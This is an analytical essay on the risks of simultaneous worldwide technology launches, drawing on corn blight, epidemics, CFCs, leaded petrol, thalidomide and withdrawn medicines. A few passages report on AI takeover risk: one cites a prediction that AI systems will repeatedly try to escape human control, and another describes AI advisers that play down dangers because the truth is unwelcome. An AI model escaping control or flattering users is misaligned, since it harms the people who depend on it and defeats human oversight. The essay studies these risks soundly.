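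Not launching a technology can also be dangerous. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected to strong precautionary rules on the ground that every option carries risks, so a rule that forbids all serious risks also forbids inaction. For example, withholding a new vaccine during a severe pandemic could allow a global catastrophe. If both launching and not launching might end in ruin, the rule can't settle the choice, and decision-makers have to go back to comparing probabilities.

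This objection seems right about the strict rule, but it doesn't undermine the distinction between local and global harms. The adding-up argument also depends on whether the harm is reversible. Texas cytoplasm spread through nearly all American corn without genetic engineering and did great damage, but the country recovered because it still had the old seed. A more workable rule might require much stronger evidence of safety before a launch that would leave no unexposed reserve than before one that would leave a substantial reserve. In the vaccine example, that could mean several vaccines of different designs, so that people don't have to choose between one untested product and none.

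### What diversity costs

Diversity makes total failure rarer but partial failure more common. If everyone uses one design with a 1% chance of a serious fault, that is also the chance that everyone is harmed. With five independent designs, each with the same 1% chance of a fault and serving a fifth of the users, the expected number of victims is the same, but the chance that all five are faulty falls to 1 in 10 billion and the chance that at least one is faulty rises to 4.9%.

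That assumes each of the five designs is as safe as a single design would have been. Five teams have to test and repair them, and if dividing the available experts among those teams doubles each design's risk to 2%, the expected number of victims doubles too. Using five designs can still be worthwhile if the main concern is a loss from which nobody could recover, but it probably isn't for a product whose worst failure is an inconvenience.

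For some dangers, using several designs makes catastrophe more likely. If one leaked pathogen or one AI model without safeguards is enough to cause a global disaster, the chance of disaster in the example is 4.9% with five designs and 1% with one. An attacker can also pick the weakest design. Someone planning a launch should therefore ask whether a catastrophe requires all the copies to fail or only one. Independent designs help protect against a worldwide outage of a service, but a few very well protected designs may be better against misuse.

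More variety can also lower quality. Hedden and Raghavan point out that bias may be easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm, because its source is clear. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, adding weaker models to a panel of frontier judges made its errors more varied. On one benchmark, the mixed panel of 11 got 91.5% of cases right by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies, but on a second benchmark the mixed panel did better. When Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market, firms hired the best people when they used the newest models, even though those models' errors were more closely correlated than those of a random selection of models. Accuracy can matter more than variety in normal conditions, which is one reason buyers tend to converge on the same few products.

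Superficial variety can add expense while giving little protection against a shared failure. Farmers in 1970 had dozens of corn hybrids that shared one cytoplasm, and a company with contracts for three AI models may have the equivalent of only 1.4 independent ones. Superficial variety can even be worse than none, because people who believe they have a backup may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

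### Checks before a launch

The main task is to find what the copies have in common. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) distinguishes the failure of a single model that underlies hundreds of applications from the synchronised failure of several separate models. An inventory of suppliers can reveal dependence on a single model. Separate models may fail alike even if they have no supplier in common, so detecting that risk requires testing the models.

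| What the copies may share | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Components | List what every version contains, including parts that don't appear in its name or description | Texas cytoplasm in many corn hybrids |
| Suppliers | Ask each supplier whom it depends on, and repeat the question further up the chain | Competing AI products that run on one company's model |
| Training data | Compare the sources where companies disclose them, and compare the models' wrong answers where they don't | text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 |
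| Update channels | Find out whether one message can change every copy at once | The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 |
| Operators | Find out whether the same staff, instructions or passwords control copies that otherwise differ | A maintenance team that repeats one mistake on every machine |

A company testing several models should record how often all of them fail on the same case, as well as how often pairs do. A small test can't rule out rare joint failures. If the company finds none in 300 cases, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below the 0.05% of the 100-country example, it would need about 6,000 cases without a joint failure. Those cases also have to resemble the conditions the company is worried about, such as an attack or a sudden change in the data.

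When the inventory finds a shared part, comparing versions that differ only in that part can show whether it is dangerous. The Wisconsin researchers did this with plants that differed only in their cytoplasm. A software company could run two versions of a system that differ only in one library or one base model, and expose both to the same faults and attacks. A good result applies only to the threats tested. The Texas cytoplasm caused no known problem for years, until a fungus that could exploit it arrived.

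If a shared part can't be removed, the people running the launch can still keep some users off it, or keep an older version without it in working order. This reserve has to be large enough to be useful and ready to expand. In 1971, the seed companies had enough resistant seed for about half a crop and needed a full growing season to produce the rest.

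## Testing the claim that slow harms leave time to act

The corn blight of 1970 crossed half a continent in about six months, too fast for seed companies to replace the vulnerable seed that year. A harm that takes years to develop may seem much less dangerous. To destroy a civilisation, a technology would have to kill or disable most people, and a slow harm would not affect them all at once. People differ in age, health and how heavily they use a product, so the most sensitive would fall ill long before the rest. On this argument, doctors would notice the early victims, researchers would find the cause, and governments would stop the harm while most people were still well.

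At first sight, the argument works even for a simultaneous launch. Suppose a product eventually makes all its users ill. Half of them fall ill within ten years, and about two-thirds do so between 6.7 and 15 years after they start. If the times follow a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the incubation periods of many infections), the number of people who are ill grows like this:

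| Years since launch | Ill, if 1 billion people start at once | Ill, if 1 million people start at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 36 |
| 3 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |
| 5 | 44 million | 44,000 |
| 10 | 500 million | 500,000 |

After three years, more than 99.8% of users are still well. The larger launch gives an earlier warning, because it produces its first 1,500 cases in about a year and a half, while a trial with a million users takes three years. But by the time of that earlier warning, almost a billion other people have used the product, and the slow harm leaves time to act only if somebody can still help them.

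### Who makes the argument

Writers on existential risk (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) often assume some version of the claim that slow harms leave time to act, without defending it at length. *Extinction of the human species* lists people's ability to learn about a threat and respond to it among the things that would have to fail before everyone died. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make response one of their three layers of defence, although they treat its success as a matter of probability.

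The essay *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* defends the idea more directly. It argues that forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster once they see it coming. Its examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, forecasts that the world would run out of resources, and the year 2000 computer bug. These examples are fair, but they include only disasters that somebody had publicly predicted, so they can't show whether people would avert a harm that nobody predicted. The year 2000 bug also had a known date, and programmers could find it by reading the code.

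Slow harms may also get less attention because of how some writers define a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who treats an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Many small harms that add up to something terrible don't fit that definition.

### Bostrom's hidden dangers

Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One kind, which Bostrom calls a Type-0 vulnerability, has a hidden risk that leads to accidental devastation, meaning that at least 15% of the world's people die or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. Responsible people go ahead with the technology after ordinary scrutiny because they wrongly expect the benefits to outweigh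 the harms.

Nuclear scientists have made a mistake of this kind on a smaller scale. In 1954 they expected an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release 6 megatons, or 8 at most. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. During the Second World War, other calculations had indicated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that the error was in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than in the wartime ones.

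Bostrom's main examples of hidden risk, an ignited atmosphere and a physics experiment that destroys the planet, would leave no time to respond. He mostly puts slow disasters in another category, Type-2b, in which very many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful. His main example is a more severe version of global warming. In one variant, greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then temperatures rise sharply. In a footnote, he imagines an industrial compound, used far more widely than CFCs were, whose effects on the climate are delayed and cumulative.

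A faulty mass product is a Type-0 risk as long as nobody knows about the harm, and better testing might reveal it. The product becomes a Type-2b risk if people learn of the harm but still profit from making or using it. More testing is then of little use, because the difficulty is getting people to stop. The slow-harm argument assumes that society will both discover the harm and get people to stop in time.

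### Five premises

The argument needs all of the following to be true:

1. The harm is visible early, while most of the damage is still to come.
2. Somebody can show that the technology causes it.
3. The people who control the technology, or others with power over them, agree to act.
4. The halt works, so that new exposure really ends.
5. People can undo the damage to those already exposed, or at least keep it from getting worse.

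If each premise has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 59%. With 80% for each, it is 33%. If the first four are true, people who haven't used the technology yet can be protected. After a simultaneous launch there are hardly any such people, so protecting nearly everyone also requires the fifth premise to be true.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than the table of cases suggests. If the illness normally affects 1,000 people a year, doctors will notice 36,000 extra cases. But if 1% of the billion users would get the illness each year anyway, there would be about 11.5 million new cases in the third year instead of 10 million. Better diagnosis, an ageing population or a change in diet might explain a 15% rise. Comparing users with non-users could help show whether the technology was responsible, but a simultaneous launch may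 have left too few non-users.

Chemicals that interfere with hormones show how hard it can be to detect a slow harm. *Extinction of the human species* cites research linking them to declining fertility, but calls it premature to treat them as an extinction threat and recommends more research. Birth rates also fall because people choose to have fewer children, and that known decline could hide a chemical's effect on fertility.

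The third premise can fail even if the warnings are clear. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the public will get used to AI systems trying to escape human control, so that an attempt slightly better than the last won't be news, and that it will be too late to react once one succeeds. This is a conjecture, but it applies to any harm that grows in small steps, because stopping may never seem urgent if each year is only a little worse than the one before.

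### Slow harms that people can see and slow harms that they can't

A "slow" harm may have a long latency, a long intervention window, or both. Only the intervention window gives people time to act, because during the latency nobody knows there is anything to act on.

Suppose two products each disable their users after ten years. The first does gradual, visible harm. It causes a slight tremor within a month, which worsens very slowly and stops worsening when people stop using the product. The second does latent harm, causing no symptoms for nine and a half years. If it takes two years from the first symptoms to find the cause and withdraw the product, users of the first product are left with a mild tremor, while everyone who has used the second from the start is disabled.

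People already exposed benefit from a response if

W > R + C

where W is the intervention window, R the response time, and C the time that treatment takes to work, which is zero if stopping is enough. People not yet exposed benefit only if the halt comes before the technology has reached everyone, which is impossible if that happens on the first day.

For people already exposed, much depends on whether the damage stops when use stops. In the example with a billion users, if each year of use adds to the damage, withdrawing the product after three years might save most of those who are still well. If a single use is enough to start the disease, withdrawal saves none of them, and they need a treatment. A good test can reveal a latent harm much sooner, as a blood test does for HIV years before the patient feels ill, but only if somebody knows what to test for.

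### Chemicals whose effects appear only worldwide

Some chemists have worked out when pollution could damage the whole planet before anyone knew about it. Persson, Breitholtz and colleagues (2013), in *Confronting Unknown Planetary Boundary Threats from Chemical Pollution*, proposed that three conditions have to be met at the same time. The group's follow-up work in 2014 applied them to chemicals whose dangers are still unknown:

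- The chemical has an unknown disruptive effect on a vital Earth system process.
- Nobody discovers the effect until it is a problem on a global scale.
- The effect is not readily reversible.

CFCs are a good example, because they were damaging the ozone layer long before anyone suspected it. A chemical poses this kind of threat only if it meets all three conditions, so preventing any one of them is enough to avoid the threat.

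A simultaneous launch makes it easier to meet the second condition. If one region uses a chemical years before the others, an effect on soil or insects can show up there first, and the rest of the world can learn from it. If all regions start together, the effect may already be global when a researcher first measures it.

Regional staging helps less with a gas that spreads through the whole atmosphere, because its effect depends on the total amount released. But a slower launch can still leave more time to act. Suppose a chemical that never breaks down has a measurable effect once there are 1 million tonnes of it in the environment, and a disastrous one at 10 million. Going from the first amount to the second takes 18 years if users add half a million tonnes a year, but only one year if a worldwide launch adds 9 million tonnes a year.

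Persson and colleagues wanted to identify dangerous chemicals in advance from how far they travel and how reversible their effects are. In follow-up work, they found that the hardest part was judging whether a chemical might have an effect nobody had thought of. They therefore recommended ranking chemicals mainly by how the environment is exposed to them, and studying vital Earth processes for signs of disruption.

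The same approach could work for other technologies. Even a company that doesn't know what could go wrong with its product can estimate how many people will have it before anyone could notice a fault, and whether the company could take it back. If nearly everyone will have the product by then and the company couldn't take it back, the launch meets two conditions similar to those for chemicals, and it is safe only if the product has no serious hidden fault.

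### What makes an epidemic controllable

Epidemiologists have a more exact result about harms that spread before anyone can see them. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and there are no control measures. An outbreak shrinks if control measures push the actual average below one.

After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, Christophe Fraser and colleagues investigated which outbreaks health workers can control without a vaccine or treatment. As *Flattening the curve is flattening the complexity of covid-19* recounts, their 2004 paper examined isolating people with symptoms and tracing and quarantining their contacts. Three quantities were especially important: the average time between one infection and the next, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms, and R₀.

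Call that share θ. If health workers perfectly isolate every patient as soon as symptoms appear, each patient has already infected an average of θ · R₀ people. The outbreak therefore shrinks only if

θ · R₀ < 1, which means θ < 1/R₀

If R₀ is 3, isolating the sick can stop an outbreak by itself only if less than a third of transmission happens before symptoms. If 10% happens before symptoms, isolation must still prevent at least 74% of the rest. If 30% does, isolation must prevent 95% of the rest.

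Delays in diagnosis make control even harder. *A renewal equation model to assess roles and limitations of contact tracing* calculates the reproduction number by multiplying a patient's infectiousness at each time after infection by the chance that the patient is still undiagnosed. A late diagnosis therefore has much the same effect as late symptoms.

SARS patients in 2003 generally developed symptoms before they became infectious, which may explain why SARS was much easier to control than COVID-19, according to *The relationship between controllability, optimal testing resource allocation, and incubation-latent period mismatch*. Even so, isolation alone might not have been enough to control it. *Model Parameters and Outbreak Control for SARS* used data from Toronto, Hong Kong and Singapore to estimate the reproduction number under perfect isolation. The median estimate was below one, but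 a quarter of the estimates were above one.

HIV is at the other extreme, because an untreated person typically feels well for years and can infect others throughout that time. Most transmission can therefore happen before the infected person looks ill, so isolating patients with AIDS could not have stopped the epidemic. HIV also develops far more slowly than SARS, so it is a clear counterexample to the idea that slow harms are easier to stop.

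COVID-19 lies between the two. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* concludes that health workers can't control an outbreak by isolating only people with symptoms if R₀ is high and people with few symptoms cause a large share of infections. Contact tracing can help because it finds some people before they fall ill, but it has limits. In a simulation in *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, tracing and isolation stopped an outbreak with an R₀ above 2.5 when less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. The formula for perfect isolation would allow up to 40% of transmission to happen before symptoms.

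A designed disease could be worse than any of these. *Extinction of the human species* describes a "stealth" pandemic, in which an infection with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before it causes symptoms. The researchers who proposed this scenario thought it would most likely start with the accidental or deliberate release of a modified pathogen.

For a technology, the closest equivalent of θ is the share of all exposure that happens before the first visible harm. In a simultaneous launch it is close to 100%, as in the stealth pandemic. But the analogy breaks down in three ways:

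- Most products don't pass from one victim to the next. They have no R₀, and there is no threshold below which the harm dies out by itself.
- A maker that still controls its product can withdraw it from everyone at once, including people without symptoms. No health authority can do this with a virus.
- Isolating a patient protects the people whom that patient would have infected next. After a simultaneous launch, almost everyone already has the product, so ending new exposure protects few people.

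A company therefore can't use the 1/R₀ threshold to determine whether its launch is safe. The threshold applies much better to technologies that copy themselves, such as computer worms or engineered organisms.

### The dispute over slow harm from AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system trying to seize power. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because economies and governments need human work. A government depends on taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work and produces most of the tax revenue, the government has less reason to care what its citizens want. The paper compares such a government with states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens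 and can more easily ignore them.

They also ask why people wouldn't notice their loss of influence and stop it. Their main answer is that each institution that could correct the others is itself under pressure. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Some remedies may only move the problem. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people have money but depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Rising wealth and better public services could also hide the loss of influence for a long time.

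This mainly challenges the third and fourth premises. People can see at least part of the harm, but it weakens those who would have to respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that in public institutions, each decision that bypasses humans leaves them a little less able to exercise judgement, until they lack the expertise and standing to challenge AI decisions.

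For example, suppose a tenth of the doctors who can read medical scans without AI retire each year and hospitals train no replacements. After seven years, fewer than half are left. If a country needs at least half of them to go back to reading scans without AI, its intervention window has closed, even if the AI hasn't yet made a serious mistake.

A similar process could affect individual users. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI system that can only give advice. Its influence grows as the user stops questioning its answers. A check before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but it tests single answers on users who still question them. Testers would have to follow the same users for months to find out how much the system's influence grows.

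Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis describes a different kind of slow harm, in which many smaller problems caused by AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually make society less resilient. Eventually a shock that society could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The loss of resilience is hidden, even though each problem may be visible. One agency may be coping with fraud and another with unemployment, without either seeing how fragile the whole system has become. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so we can't tell from the hypothesis how much time there is to intervene or whether it is already too late.

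*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment for later. According to the notes, if an AI system or a small group seizes power suddenly, it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious. But if people lose influence gradually, they will have time to understand the loss as it happens and powerful AI to help them respond.

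The notes also give reasons to doubt that everyone would lose power. If AI systems do what their owners want, the people who own capital and run governments should keep control. They are few enough to coordinate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them. The notes' guess is that a future in which all humans lose power even with AI technically under control is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

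These are good reasons to doubt the most extreme outcome, but they are less reassuring about the others, because most people would still lose power if only a small elite kept it. Responding later also requires that people can get honest advice and want to hear it. The notes themselves describe a scenario in which most people choose AI systems that play down the danger, because the truth is unwelcome, and companies compete to provide such systems.

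People who can see a change happening may still be unable to stop it. In an interview published by Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth went to others and they lost their position. Many other people eventually gained from the change, however. Duvenaud also mentions kings, who now have little real power. English kings lost much of theirs through civil war and revolution, so that change was neither subtle nor peaceful.

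In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and creative workers have recently gone on strike over AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are now often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If so, some countries could serve as a comparison group for others, and perhaps as an unexposed reserve.

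This is a strong objection to any forecast in which society does nothing. But the machine-breakers show only that people notice and resist. Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived, and factories went on to use the machines. Resistance to AI could also lead to severe social conflict, which Jedlička considers a serious possibility, so a strong public reaction would not necessarily make the outcome safe.

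The dispute is about whether people could still take control back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing influence with no realistic way of ever regaining it. People delegate decisions all the time while keeping the power to change the rules, so the number of decisions AI makes is a poor measure of the danger. It would be more useful to test regularly whether a hospital, a company or a ministry can still overrule its AI systems and work without them for a while.

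Gradual disempowerment seems to be a largely visible harm, but it is unknown how long people would be able to intervene. That is better than a latent harm that becomes visible only once it is permanent. But waiting for more evidence makes sense only if intervention remains possible in the meantime, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

### A test for an intervention window

People planning a launch can ask five questions about any harm they suspect:

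1. What is the earliest sign that someone could measure, and how long after exposure would it appear?
2. With whom could investigators compare the users to show that the technology is the cause?
3. How long after exposure does the damage become permanent, and does it stop getting worse when use stops?
4. How long would detection, decision and halt take, judging by rehearsals or similar cases?
5. Would the harm, or growing dependence on the technology, slow down any of those steps?

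Suppose the first sign appears after two years and the damage becomes permanent after five, leaving three years to act. If investigators need 18 months to find the cause, deciding on a halt and carrying it out takes another year, and treatment takes three months to work, the response takes two years and nine months. A delay of more than three months in any step would make the response too late for the first users. Without a comparison group, finding the cause would probably take longer than 18 months.

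Planners who can't answer the first or third question don't know whether they will have time to act, and shouldn't count on it. Nobody can answer either question for a harm that no one has thought of. For such harms, it is safer to keep a large part of the population unexposed until the first users have had the technology for longer than the latency planners want to guard against.

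## How long past warnings took to produce action

The five premises of the slow-harm argument can be checked against technologies that did serious harm in the past century. Two of the best documented, leaded petrol and CFCs, came from the same engineer, Thomas Midgley of General Motors. He discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stops petrol engines from knocking, and in 1928 he helped develop CFCs as a safer coolant for refrigerators. Developed countries stopped making CFCs for almost all uses 22 years after the first scientific warning. Leaded petrol was still on sale somewhere in the world 99 years after the first warning about it.

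### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs don't burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers put them into refrigerators from the 1930s and into spray cans, foams and air conditioners after the Second World War. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere over several years, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Ultraviolet light there splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

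Molina and Rowland based their 1974 warning about CFCs on a calculation, about ten years before anyone noticed the harm. They knew to make the calculation because the British scientist James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, using an instrument he had invented.

The first response was partial. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. World production fell, but it soon rose again as refrigeration, foams and electronics used more CFCs.

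In 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had dropped by more than a third. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". An American satellite had also measured the low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts these chemicals, on 16 September 1987, before scientists agreed on the cause of the hole. Research aircraft were still flying into the hole that month to collect the measurements that tied the loss to chlorine. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. After the proof came in, amendments in 1990 and 1992 required developed countries to phase out CFCs completely by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years,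 but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, whose replacements it expected to sell.

In 2009, a NASA-led team simulated a world without the Montreal Protocol, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In the simulation, the world lost 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. Ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere stayed roughly constant until about 2053, and then almost all of it disappeared within five years. People who had waited for clear signs of damage there would have had almost no time to respond, since CFCs remain in the air for decades.

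The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. According to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency (WMO), the level of these substances over Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back from its peak around 2000. One common type, CFC-12, lasts about a century in the atmosphere on average, so half of it remains about 70 years after emissions stop.

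Weather also makes it hard to judge progress from any one year. The 2025 ozone hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The cause was an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. A scientist quoted by NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, estimated that this hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their peak.

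In 2022 the treaty's scientists expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The latest estimate for the Antarctic hole is the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting substances as raw materials for other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that emissions from this use are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years, to 2073. That date probably refers to the level of the chemicals rather than to ozone itself, since it is much later than the 2040 expected for most of the world.

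The ozone layer is the best evidence for the slow-harm argument, because people discovered a global harm, agreed on its cause and stopped it before it became a catastrophe. They were also lucky. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have developed similar compounds with bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. Crutzen thought the world would then have had a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before anyone was prepared to understand it. When Midgley's team chose chlorine, nobody knew that the choice mattered for the ozone layer.

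### Leaded petrol

Warnings about leaded petrol came before the first sale. People had known for centuries that lead is poisonous, and in October 1922 a chemist at the US Public Health Service warned that lead from exhausts could endanger public health. Drivers in Dayton, Ohio, bought the first leaded petrol in February 1923.

In October 1924 five workers died after making tetraethyl lead, the petrol additive, at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and dozens more became ill, some with violent hallucinations. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and in 1925 its makers suspended sales. The Surgeon General then called a conference at which Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, correctly predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

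A government committee had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning from the petrol. In January 1926 it reported that there were no good grounds for a ban, provided that makers and sellers followed safety rules. It also warned that longer use might reveal chronic disease and recommended further studies with public money. Congress did not fund them, and sales resumed. Because of the committee's study, officials tolerated leaded petrol for about 40 years.

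During those decades the industry paid for most of the research. Its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead occurs naturally in the human body, that the body can get rid of ordinary amounts, and that anyone who wanted restrictions should first prove harm at those amounts. To find the normal level, Kehoe measured lead in people with no obvious exposure, including farmers in a remote Mexican village. But the villagers also took in lead, partly from the glaze on their dishes, so the level he treated as natural was only a common one. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had needed a lead-free laboratory to measure the age of the Earth, estimated that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount, and no American city had an unexposed group left for comparison.

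The medical proof came later still, in 1979, when the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues compared Massachusetts schoolchildren with high and low levels of lead in their baby teeth. None had symptoms of poisoning, but the high-lead group scored about four points lower on IQ tests. Doctors could not have found this by examining one child at a time, because an IQ four points below average is normal for an individual child.

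By then the United States was already reducing lead in petrol, largely because lead ruins catalytic converters, which carmakers began fitting in 1975 to meet limits on other pollutants. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the fall in lead sold in petrol. The United States completed its ban for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

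McFarland, Hauer and Reuben calculated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or 2.6 per person. The UN Environment Programme credits the worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol with preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year and saving 2.4 trillion dollars. The dollar figure is less certain because the underlying study includes a large, disputed effect of lead on crime. Leaded petrol shows that a society can leave a serious harm in place for most of a century while functioning well enough not to notice it, though neither estimate suggests that the harm threatened civilisation's survival.

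The third premise, that people in control will agree to act, therefore failed for leaded petrol. The second also failed for about 50 years, but largely because the companies that profited also controlled the research that could have shown the cause.

### Thalidomide

The sedative thalidomide harmed people much faster. The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling it in October 1957, and companies in dozens of countries followed. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for nausea and sleeplessness. Even a single dose taken between about the third and the fifth or sixth week after conception could stop a baby's arms and legs from developing normally. The drug affected more than 10,000 children, many of whom died soon after birth.

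The malformations caused by thalidomide were apparent at birth, only about eight months after the dose, but detection still took almost four years. West Germany had no central register of malformations, each hospital saw a few cases, and many mothers had forgotten taking a common sleeping pill. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, found that many more remembered when asked about it by name. In mid-November 1961 he told the manufacturer, Grünenthal, that he suspected the drug. The company resisted at first but withdrew it before the end of the month, after a newspaper published the story. Britain followed within days. Japanese companies went on selling thalidomide until September 1962.

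After Lenz identified the cause, halting sales took less than two weeks. This was too late for children already exposed in the womb, who continued to be born until the summer of 1962. The chance to prevent their injuries had passed within days or weeks of the dose, before their mothers looked pregnant.

The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, did not approve thalidomide. The American company applied in September 1960. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more, especially after a British doctor reported nerve damage in patients who had taken the drug for a long time. She also asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. The application was still open 14 months after it was filed, when the news came from Germany.

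Thalidomide harmed about 5,000 children in West Germany, out of roughly 4 million births during the years it was sold there. The United States had more than 4 million births in 1961 alone, so at the same rate, each year of sales could have harmed about 5,000 American children. The actual number was at least 17, and some of these cases occurred because the company had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called clinical trials.

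When Frances Kelsey delayed the approval of thalidomide in the United States, she didn't know that it caused birth defects. She had other doubts about the drug, and the delay lasted long enough for the birth defects to appear in other countries. A staged launch can also protect those who wait from harms that nobody has thought of, but only if somebody else goes first, as American children were safer because West German, British and Australian children had already been exposed.

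### 462 withdrawn medicines

Thalidomide is a famous drug, so it may not be typical. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson studied how regulators usually respond in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016). They searched official lists, regulators' websites, reference books and medical databases for prescription medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of suspected harm. They excluded herbal and over-the-counter products and withdrawals for commercial reasons. For each medicine, they recorded the years of its launch, the first published report of the reaction, and the first withdrawal in any country.

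| Median interval | All 462 medicines | Launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The delays varied widely. For a quarter of the medicines, 15 years or more passed between the first report and the first withdrawal. Faster reporting alone did not speed up the decisions that followed.

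Regulators have probably improved less than the table suggests. The study covers withdrawals up to 2013, so it could include a medicine launched in 2005 only if it was withdrawn within eight years, but could include one launched in 1965 even if it was withdrawn 40 years later. Newer medicines would therefore have shorter delays in this sample even if regulators had not become any faster.

The table also understates how long people remained exposed, because it counts only the first withdrawal. Only 43 of the medicines (9.3%) were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 (39%) were withdrawn in just one country. Some of those 179 may never have been sold in many other countries. But the gaps between continents suggest that many patients kept taking medicines that regulators elsewhere had rejected. European countries withdrew 309 of the medicines and African countries 63, and delays were usually longer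 in Africa. The median of three years to the first withdrawal is therefore an optimistic estimate of the response time for a medicine launched everywhere at once.

For 71% of the drugs, the best evidence before withdrawal came from case reports, which are doctors' descriptions of individual patients. Case reports can reveal an unusual reaction soon after a dose, but drugs that slightly raise the risk of a common disease may be missing from the 462 because nobody connected them with the harm.

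### Ignored warnings and false alarms

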